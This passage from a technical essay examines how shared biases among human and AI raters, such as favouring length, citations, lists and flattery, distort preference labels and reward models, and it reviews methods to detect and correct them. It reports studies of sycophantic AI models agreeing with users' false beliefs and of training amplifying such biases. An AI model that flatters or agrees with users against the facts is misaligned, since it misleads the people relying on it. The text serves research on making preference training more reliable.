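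Visitors also favoured responses with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim they were attached to and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. An AI model classified the citations by relevance in about 800 conversations. These are only correlations, and responses that are long or have many references may be better in ways the researchers did not measure.

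Other raters seem more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, the length coefficient was 0.141 and people preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people who judged research answers preferred fewer but more diverse citations and marked down responses whose reference lists did not match the text, though longer answers still had a win rate 21 points higher. The length coefficient may be smaller in SciArena than in Search Arena because the raters were more careful or because the questions were different, since Search Arena's visitors cared much less about length when they wanted a fact.

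*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, to separate that feature from the quality that often comes with it. A language model rewrote each response to make it longer, turn it into a list, fill it with jargon, flatter the user or make it vague. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 across the five features, so people slightly preferred the less exaggerated versions.

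The same study found a different pattern in reward models, with an average correlation of +0.36 for a strong model. The researchers traced part of this to the training data. When only one of two responses contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Training on such data can make a reward model score lists and jargon highly in themselves, even if raters chose those responses for their content. Higher scores for longer responses are therefore poor evidence that raters prefer length. Reward models differed least from people on lists, so people may well favour lists too.

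Raters may err together more often in ordinary labelling than they did in this experiment. The experiment's long responses were padded with redundant phrases, which are easier to spot than a few unnecessary paragraphs, and participants had to justify every choice in writing. Hired raters with a quota, or visitors clicking on a preferred reply, may read less closely.

### Confidence and agreement

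A confident tone makes people more likely to believe a response. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people read an AI model's messages about its moves in a puzzle and judged whether the moves were correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated correctness at 77.6 when the messages were generic, 67.3 when more detailed and 56.1 when hedged. They were also better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the messages were hedged. Another version placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which is a weak guide to its errors. Ratings were still only 61.5, but people were not clearly better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Hedging thus lowers people's estimate of a response even when it does little to help them judge it. However, the experiment measured belief, and a rater choosing between two responses might reward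 honest hedging for other reasons.

The evidence conflicts on whether raters favour responses that agree with the user. In the controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI raters chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rated AI responses higher when the responses took their side. The study used personal disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each of 804 participants read one dispute and a response that either took that person's side or followed the forum's verdict. Putting themselves in the user's place, participants rated the quality of the supportive response 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to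 0.97). When another 800 people discussed conflicts from their own lives with an AI model, the supportive version scored 0.46 points higher. The forum's verdict is a standard from outside the experiment, but it is still the judgement of a human majority.

People may like sycophantic responses without thinking them more useful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

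Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary AI model with versions of it instructed to be objective or sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary model 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. These discussions concerned contested opinions, not the factual questions used to measure accuracy, and people may have marked the objective version down more for its tone than for disagreeing.

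The results may conflict because the people who showed no preference were reading a stranger's question, while those who favoured agreement were judging as the user. This explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who label replies to their own prompts. But the experiments also differ in how the agreeing responses were written and in whether people compared two responses or rated one.

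Leans of these sizes would hardly show up in an error correlation. Suppose that raters without a length bias would choose the better response 70 per cent of the time, and that all raters have a lean of 0.334 towards the longer response, which is the better one in half the pairs. They are then right 77 per cent of the time when the longer response is better and 63 per cent when the shorter one is. The resulting error correlation is only 0.02, so a developer who checked nothing else would think her raters nearly independent and miss the lean.

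### Common causes

Raters who never meet can still share influences, such as one vendor's policies and software. To find these influences, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for sudden changes in labels when a vendor or developer revises its instructions. If raters in different places change their choices on the same day, and the prompts and responses are of the same kind as before, the new instructions are the likely cause. The change could bring labels closer to the underlying preference or further from it, so it shows only that the instructions affect the raters together.

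The mix of items that raters see can also shift everyone's judgement. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports two studies in which people looked for a target whose frequency varied. When targets were rarer, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. Combining answers mostly reduced both kinds of error, but the combined answers still shifted with target frequency in the same direction as individual ones. Raters who seldom see a dangerous response may overlook one for the same reason, though the studies did not involve preference labels.

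AI tools are another shared cause of error if raters consult them. A single model that all raters consult has the same effect as the opinion leader described earlier. If each rater takes three labels in ten from the model, the model is as accurate as the raters, and the raters' own errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' errors is again 0.09. Any number of such raters then provides at most as much information as 11 independent ones. If each rater instead consults a different model, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.44, as on RewardBench, the correlation between raters' errors is 0.04 and the limit is 25 independent raters.

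Jha found that three AI raters all agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests, but did not test, that the models had learned from crowd workers' labels during training. The same pattern would appear if the crowd workers had consulted AI models.

Developers who mix human and AI raters therefore cannot treat agreement between them as confirmation that a label is correct. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking such labels, allows that raters can agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias.

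### How to measure it

A developer could measure the error correlation among her own raters at modest cost. She would take a random sample of the pairs she normally sends out and have, say, ten raters label each one, five from each of two vendors. She should record who gave each label and keep the raters from conferring.

She then needs to know which response is better without relying on a vote. For some pairs she can run the code or check the sources. For others she can plant an error in a copy of a good response. Whoever does the checking should not see the raters' labels. The results will apply only to kinds of pair that have a checkable answer, which excludes matters of taste.

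Let $N$ be the number of checked pairs, $m$ the number of labels on each, and $w_i$ the number of wrong labels on pair $i$. The error rate $e$, the rate $e_2$ at which two raters of the same pair are both wrong, and the error correlation are

$$e=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m},\qquad e_2=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{m(m-1)},\qquad \hat\phi=\frac{e_2-e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

This gives an average correlation even if no two raters have labelled more than a few of the same pairs. The developer should calculate it once for two raters from the same vendor and once for two raters from different vendors.

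Finally, she sorts the pairs into difficulty bands and repeats Kohli's shuffle. The measure of difficulty should come from other people, for example how much a separate group of raters disagreed, because bands based on the errors under study would remove the correlation she is trying to explain.

Suppose raters' errors have a correlation of 0.15 within vendors and 0.10 between them, and that shuffling labels within difficulty bands leaves 0.06. The 0.05 difference between the first two figures comes from something that raters at the same vendor share, and hiring from more vendors would average it out. Measured difficulty accounts for 0.06 of the remaining 0.10. The other 0.04 could come from difficulty that the bands missed or from a bias that raters at all vendors share.

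Detecting differences this small requires a large sample. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 questions, but even with 1,000 the confidence interval for the mean correlation ran from about 0.36 to 0.42. A developer who wants to distinguish 0.15 from 0.10 should therefore plan for at least 1,000 checked pairs (10,000 labels).

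## Whether a shared bias can be detected and removed

A developer can measure how often raters err together without knowing which of their shared tastes are mistakes. As the flattery example showed, even unlimited labels determine only the sum of utility and shared bias. A fitted gap of 0.4 towards flattery may reflect a true preference, or a bias of 0.7 that outweighs a true gap of 0.3 against it. To tell which, the developer needs an assumption or evidence from outside the labels.

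### Why more labels cannot separate bias from preference

Researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour face a general version of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They call the rule that turns her goals into actions a planner, and write

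$$p(R)=\pi,$$

where $R$ is what she wants, $p$ is the planner and $\pi$ is her behaviour. For any $R$ at all, some planner satisfies this equation, because $p$ can ignore $R$ and simply output $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goals.

Raters who usually choose flattering responses may want flattery and pursue it without error. They may want nothing in particular and choose flattery by reflex, or they may dislike flattery and reliably choose what they dislike. We would normally dismiss such odd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that it doesn't help. All three explanations need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is longer, because it has to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers shift what people will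 pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Every account also has a mirror image of about the same length, with the signs of both the goals and the planner reversed. (The claim that realistic accounts are longer rests on argument, not proof, and all these lengths depend on the programming language.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which no observation can supply. The logit model makes two such assumptions. It takes $\lambda$ to be positive, which excludes raters who choose what they dislike, and it sets the shared bias to zero, which counts every taste that raters share as part of the underlying preference.

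Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A model that predicted her behaviour perfectly would reproduce her mistakes too, so predictive accuracy doesn't show whether a model has captured what she wants. He calls the model of her errors "the main affair" because it determines which parts of her behaviour an AI system should discard.

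Reward models have the same difficulty, because developers usually test them on labels held back from training. In the flattery example, a reward model that has learned the bias predicts a 60 per cent share for the flattering response and has an average loss of 0.67 on new labels. One that has learned the true preference predicts 43 per cent and has a loss of 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50 per cent. A developer who chooses the model with the lower loss will therefore choose the biased one.

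Both arguments leave open the possibility of correcting a shared bias. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a few of these might be enough. Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right.

### Scoring the raters

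One common approach estimates a reliability score for each rater from the labels themselves. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the original version in 1979, for doctors who recorded conflicting observations of the same patients. Their method estimates how often each rater reports each answer when a given answer is true. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the labels, with more weight on reliable raters, and re-estimating each rater's reliability from her agreement with those answers.

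Crowd-BT, published in 2013, extends the idea to comparisons. Rater $s$ chooses response $i$ over response $j$ with probability

$$\eta_s\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_j-r_i),$$

where $\eta_s$ is 1 for a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, one half for one who guesses and 0 for one who reverses every answer. The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model instead gives each rater her own rationality parameter:

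$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j\mid s)=\sigma\big(\lambda_s(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

In the heterogeneous model, a guessing rater has $\lambda_s=0$ and a reversed rater has a negative $\lambda_s$. This model differs most from Crowd-BT when one response is far better. In Crowd-BT, a rater with $\eta_s=0.95$ chooses the better response at most 95 per cent of the time, which fits someone who occasionally clicks at random. In the heterogeneous model, even a careless rater with a positive $\lambda_s$ is almost certain to choose the better response once the gap is wide enough.

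When raters differ in care, estimating each rater's reliability reduces the number of labels needed. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* that this yields more precise scores than treating all raters alike. For example, if half the raters have $\lambda=2$ and half have $\lambda=0.5$, weighting them correctly improves precision on close pairs as much as collecting 36 per cent more labels. The proof assumes that labels are independent given the true scores and reliabilities, so it does not cover a bias that the model omits.

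Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the heterogeneous model with a faster algorithm that needs no test questions with known answers. In each round it updates a rater's parameter to

$$\lambda_s=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i\omega_i d_i^2},$$

where the sums run over her labels, $d_i$ is the current score of the response she chose minus the score of the one she rejected, and $\omega_i$ is a positive weight that the algorithm recalculates each round. A rater therefore counts as reliable if she tends to choose responses that already have higher scores.

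They tested the algorithm on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 crowd workers about which of two photographed people was older. It put 79.2 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0 per cent for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. On a smaller set of judgements about which of two texts was harder to read, the algorithm scored 69.6 per cent and the Bradley-Terry model 68.0 per cent, and Crowd-BT did slightly better than both.

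Reliability scores helped much more when the researchers added simulated spammers to the age dataset. Some spammers answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen and some reversed their answers. As spammers rose to 44 per cent of the workforce, the ordinary model's ranking got much worse, while the models with reliability scores held up best. None of the simulated spammers favoured a feature of the items, such as grey hair. In the original data, about one pair in five stayed in the wrong order with or without reliability scores, perhaps partly because some people look older than they are to nearly everyone.

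Shejole and colleagues also prove that each round of their algorithm makes the observed labels more probable, and that it settles at a point where small changes don't improve the fit. The algorithm therefore finds a good fit, but not necessarily the best one, and even the best fit would recover the underlying preference only if the model were true. Their guarantee for the individual rounds also requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of workers times the number of items. For the photographs, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons.

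Labels cannot establish which raters are reversed, because changing the sign of every score and every $\lambda_s$ leaves all the products $\lambda_s(r_i-r_j)$, and so the predicted labels, the same. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied how a method of this kind settles the ambiguity by simulating ten raters in all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed. When training began with all scores equal, the method recovered the right direction about 99 per cent of the time if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and failed if they were outnumbered. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it learned the opposite of the true preference in all 200 runs.

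### When eight raters in ten favour length

Raters with a shared bias are not reversed, since they still respond to quality, but they can still make accurate raters look unreliable. Suppose that ten raters label the same pairs many times. In half the pairs, which we can call the equal pairs, the longer response is exactly as good as the shorter one. In the other half, the unequal pairs, the shorter response is better by 1. Eight raters lean towards length by 1.1 and two do not. (All figures are on the logit scale.)

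| | Eight raters choose the longer | Two raters choose the longer | All ten choose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Unequal pairs | 52% | 27% | 47% |

With equal weights, the Bradley-Terry model scores the longer response 0.85 higher when the two are equally good, and the shorter response 0.10 higher when the shorter one is better. The model badly overrates length but still ranks the better response first in the unequal pairs.

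The next step is to update each rater's estimated reliability, $\lambda_s$. On the equal pairs, the eight raters usually choose the longer response, which has the higher score, so their differences $d_i$ are mostly positive and large. The two accurate raters split evenly on these pairs, because neither response is better, and their differences cancel. On the unequal pairs, the accurate raters choose the shorter response 73 per cent of the time, but its score is only 0.10 higher, so these choices add little to their estimated reliability. After one round, their estimated reliability is about 12 per cent of that of the other eight.

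The scores then depend almost entirely on the eight raters, and the longer response comes to score higher in the unequal pairs too. From then on, each time the accurate raters choose the better response, their estimated reliability falls. When the process settles, the longer response scores 0.12 higher in the unequal pairs, and the two accurate raters have a $\lambda_s$ of −0.09, while the others have 1. A value of −0.09 means that the model treats their choices as almost random, with a slight tendency to choose the lower-scored response.

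Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, build Crowd-BT's formula into the training of language models. If a rater's reliability is $\eta$ and the model currently gives her choice a probability of $p$, her label has a weight of

$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)},$$

and the opposite label has the remaining weight of $1-w$. With $\eta=0.8$ and $p=0.1$, $w$ is 0.31, so training pushes more strongly against her choice than towards it. This is helpful if she misclicked but harmful if she noticed an error that others missed. The authors accept that, for an algorithm that seeks a single preference, systematic disagreement is functionally equivalent to noise. They raised win rates by up to 7.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI model judges the responses. They also prove that the method recovers each rater's true reliability, but only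 if the trained model already matches the true preference, a condition that a shared bias breaks.

### Looking for bias in the pattern of agreement

Raters who share a bias rarely share it equally, and the differences between them could reveal it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each rater's score as the result of several hidden factors. One is the quality of the response, and the others are confounders, such as a preference for longer responses, that influence many raters at once. The model assumes that raters are independent given quality and the confounders, apart from a few direct links between particular raters. This is a weaker assumption than independence given quality alone.

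CARE has two versions. The simpler one extracts the main patterns in how raters' scores vary together. The other sorts raters into three groups that are independent given the hidden factors, then multiplies together scores from all three groups. These triple products can separate factors that pairwise correlations would leave mixed.

Both versions still need a way to identify which factor is quality. By default they take it to be the strongest shared pattern, which assumes that raters respond to quality more than to anything else they have in common. Suppose that all ten raters respond equally to quality, eight respond just as strongly to length, and the two features vary by the same amount. A simple average of their scores gives length 80 per cent as much weight as quality. Using the strongest shared pattern raises this to 88 per cent, because it gives the two raters who ignore length about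 half the weight of the others. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for the simpler version excludes this case by assuming that the patterns for quality and for each confounder are unrelated across raters. This assumption is hard to satisfy when raters respond positively to both.

The table shows the percentage of AI raters' labels that match the reference answer on five preference datasets. The raters have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

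| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE, simpler version | CARE, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The three-group version of CARE beat majority voting on every dataset, by 21 points on summaries. The simpler version did worse than majority voting on three of the five datasets, and Dawid-Skene did about 15 points worse on both PKU datasets. A developer without reference answers could not have known which method to trust. The reference answers for preference data come mostly from people, so these results show that CARE can bring AI raters closer to human judgement, but they do not show that it removes a bias that people share.

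CARE can, however, suggest biases that nobody had thought of. On a set of reviews of scientific papers, one of its confounders had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the review. In another test, Zhao and colleagues compared scores for responses with and without added emojis and formatting or a fake citation. Compared with a simple average of the raters, CARE reduced the effect of these additions by only about 25–30%. On a ten-point scale, the average change in score fell from 0.51 to 0.38 for emojis and formatting, and from 0.33 to 0.23 for fake citations.

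Kohli is more pessimistic, since standard reweighting closed at most 11 per cent of the accuracy gap between the nine AI raters and independent ones. Weighting the models by their known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, and Dawid-Skene lowered it to 70.7 per cent. The best stable result was Dawid-Skene's gain from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that the panel is equivalent to about two independent raters, that no weighting can raise this to three, and that methods like CARE face the same limit, but did not test CARE.

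The argument goes too far, because the effective number of raters measures the precision of an average, and subtraction can remove errors that averaging cannot. If one rater's score is quality plus a bias and another's is quality plus twice that bias, doubling the first score and subtracting the second leaves only quality. The result has five times the noise variance of a single rater's score, and the developer has to know how biased each rater is. If the first rater were unbiased, the same subtraction would introduce a bias in the opposite direction. Kohli tried weights based on the correlations between errors, calculated using the correct answers. These weights closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

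### Checked answers and matched pairs

A modest number of checked answers can measure a bias directly. Take pairs in which the developer knows which response is better, and suppose she suspects that raters favour length. Let $a_+$ be the raters' accuracy when the better response is the longer one, and $a_-$ their accuracy when it is the shorter one. If the true gaps are equally wide in both groups, a lean towards length adds to the log-odds of a correct answer in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other, so half the difference is the lean:

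$$\hat b=\frac12\left[\log\frac{a_+}{1-a_+}-\log\frac{a_-}{1-a_-}\right].$$

With accuracies of 77 and 63 per cent, the estimate is 0.34. If each group contains 500 pairs with one label each, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.20 to 0.48. A developer who knows which bias to look for can therefore use 1,000 labels to find one that error correlations would hardly reveal.

The method assumes that the checkers are right and that raters are as biased on pairs nobody can check as they are on the checked pairs. A preference for longer responses measured on computer code may not carry over to condolence letters. Checked pairs with obvious answers also reveal little about bias. Labelling platforms often screen raters with such pairs, but a biased rater passes easily. If the better response leads by 4 logits, a rater with a bias of 0.7 toward the worse one still chooses correctly 96 per cent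 of the time, compared with 98 per cent for an unbiased rater. When the lead is only 0.3, the same bias makes her choose the worse response more often than the better one.

A developer can use matched pairs to detect a shared bias without knowing which responses are better. The developer edits a response to change one feature, such as its length, and asks raters to compare the two versions. If the edit leaves quality unchanged, any preference for one version is bias. For example, if raters choose the padded version in 58 per cent of comparisons, the bias is 0.32 in log-odds. This method doesn't assume that raters err independently, but the developer must judge that the feature has no value in itself and that the edit changed nothing else.

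She cannot subtract the result from scores for ordinary pairs. The two versions are near-copies, which can more than double the measured gap, so subtracting it would penalise length far too heavily. Artificial padding may also differ from the extra length in ordinary answers. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that people can reject obvious padding in a matched pair and still favour longer answers in ordinary use.

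### Giving the bias its own term

A developer can also write the bias into the model, fit it along with the scores and discard it afterwards. A 2024 model called BARP does this for groups of items. In the form that Shejole and colleagues give, rater $s$ chooses $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r_i-r_j+\theta_s(g_i-g_j)\big),$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if item $i$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_s$ is the rater's bias towards the group. If the group is responses written as lists, $\theta_s$ measures how much she overrates lists.

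But the original ambiguity remains, because adding 0.5 to the score of every list and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's $\theta_s$ leaves all the predicted labels the same. The developer can estimate from the labels how raters differ in their taste for lists, but not whether their average taste is a bias. She has to set the average by assumption, for example that lists are no better than other responses overall or that some rater is unbiased.

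FactorBT, a model published in 2019, shows when a bias term works well. It assumes that a rater sometimes compares the items and sometimes follows irrelevant features of the task, such as which item is on the left. Because the same response can appear on either side, the model can separate the effect of position from the quality of the response. But a response's length is the same on either side, so the model cannot separate a taste for length from the value of what the extra words contain.

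The usual correction for length bias fits a coefficient for the difference in length and then sets it to zero. In Search Arena, this coefficient was 0.334. Suppose 0.2 of it reflects useful detail that the model's other features miss. Setting the coefficient to zero would then remove a bias of 0.134 toward longer responses but introduce a bias of 0.2 against them, making the scores less accurate.

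### Changing what raters do

If raters in different conditions want the same things but are biased to different degrees, comparing their labels will reveal part of the bias. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who label replies to their own prompts suggests an experiment in which a developer randomly assigns prompts to the people who wrote them or to independent raters. If agreeing responses win 60 per cent of labels from prompt writers and 55 per cent from independent raters, authorship adds about 0.2 to the estimated reward gap. The comparison cannot show whether the remaining gap of 0.2 is also bias, because both groups may share it. Giving some raters reliable sources would test how much of the remaining gap arises because raters share the user's misconception.

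Another approach is to ask raters to predict each other's answers. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Many people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer a response with a convincing fake citation to an honest one, and predict that 80 per cent will choose it. The other 40 per cent spot the fake but predict that 70 per cent will miss it. On average, raters predict that 24 per cent will choose the honest response, but 40 per cent do, so the method selects it.

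The method doesn't require raters' errors to be independent, but it does require some raters to know the right answer and realise that others don't. This is plausible when the error is missing a fake citation, but much less so when it comes from a shared taste. If all raters like flattery equally and expect others to like it too, their predictions will match the actual share of votes for each answer, and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

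Response times are less useful against a shared bias. The method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues relies on people deciding faster when they perceive a larger difference, but a bias changes the difference they perceive. A rater charmed by a flattering response will choose it quickly, and her speed will look like evidence that the response is much better.

### Penalising agreement

A developer who cannot correct the labels can still try to stop training from amplifying the bias. Shapira and colleagues look for a trained model that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the original model did, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. They prove that exactly one such model exists for each prompt, and that subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing response produces it. The penalty is

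$$c(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\mid A=0\big]}\right\},$$

where $A$ is 1 for agreeing responses and 0 for correcting ones, and $\beta$ is the strength of training. When agreement has no advantage in training, the penalty is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise it cancels the advantage exactly, while leaving the relative odds within each group of responses unchanged.

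In the earlier example, where training with $\beta=5$ made the flattering response much more common, the formula gives a penalty of 0.4, which keeps that response's frequency at 50 per cent. This prevents the harm that training would have done, but recovering the underlying preference would require subtracting the full bias of 0.7.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents agreement from rising on average. They do not test either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

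Both versions require knowing which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a user may only imply a belief, that a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose that, in the example, the detector misses one in five agreeing responses because they only hint at agreement. With the same penalty of 0.4, the share of agreeing responses rises from 50 to 69 per cent, and the detector now misses most of them.

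### How much repair can achieve

The best argument for these methods is that they help even when they miss some biases, because each bias removed lowers the most utility a developer can lose by picking the highest-scoring response. If she can lose up to 0.7 from a bias towards flattery and up to 0.3 from a bias towards lists, removing the first reduces the possible loss from 1.0 to 0.3, even if she never discovers the second. Researchers have already named many of the likely biases, including length, lists, flattery and position, and some of the tests need only about a thousand labels. CARE might find others, provided that raters differ in how strongly they hold them.

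However, a developer can correct only for a bias that she has thought to name or has independent evidence of. A bias that all raters share equally does not show up in their disagreements, and if the people who check the answers share it too, checking will not reveal it. Training also continues to exploit any bias that remains. With $\beta=5$, the undiscovered bias of 0.3 still multiplies the odds of a list by 4.5.

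Calling a preference a bias is a judgement about what people ought to want. Participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiment favoured responses that took the user's side. A developer might call this a bias or an upset person's reasonable wish for support. Asking the raters which it was would provide new evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.
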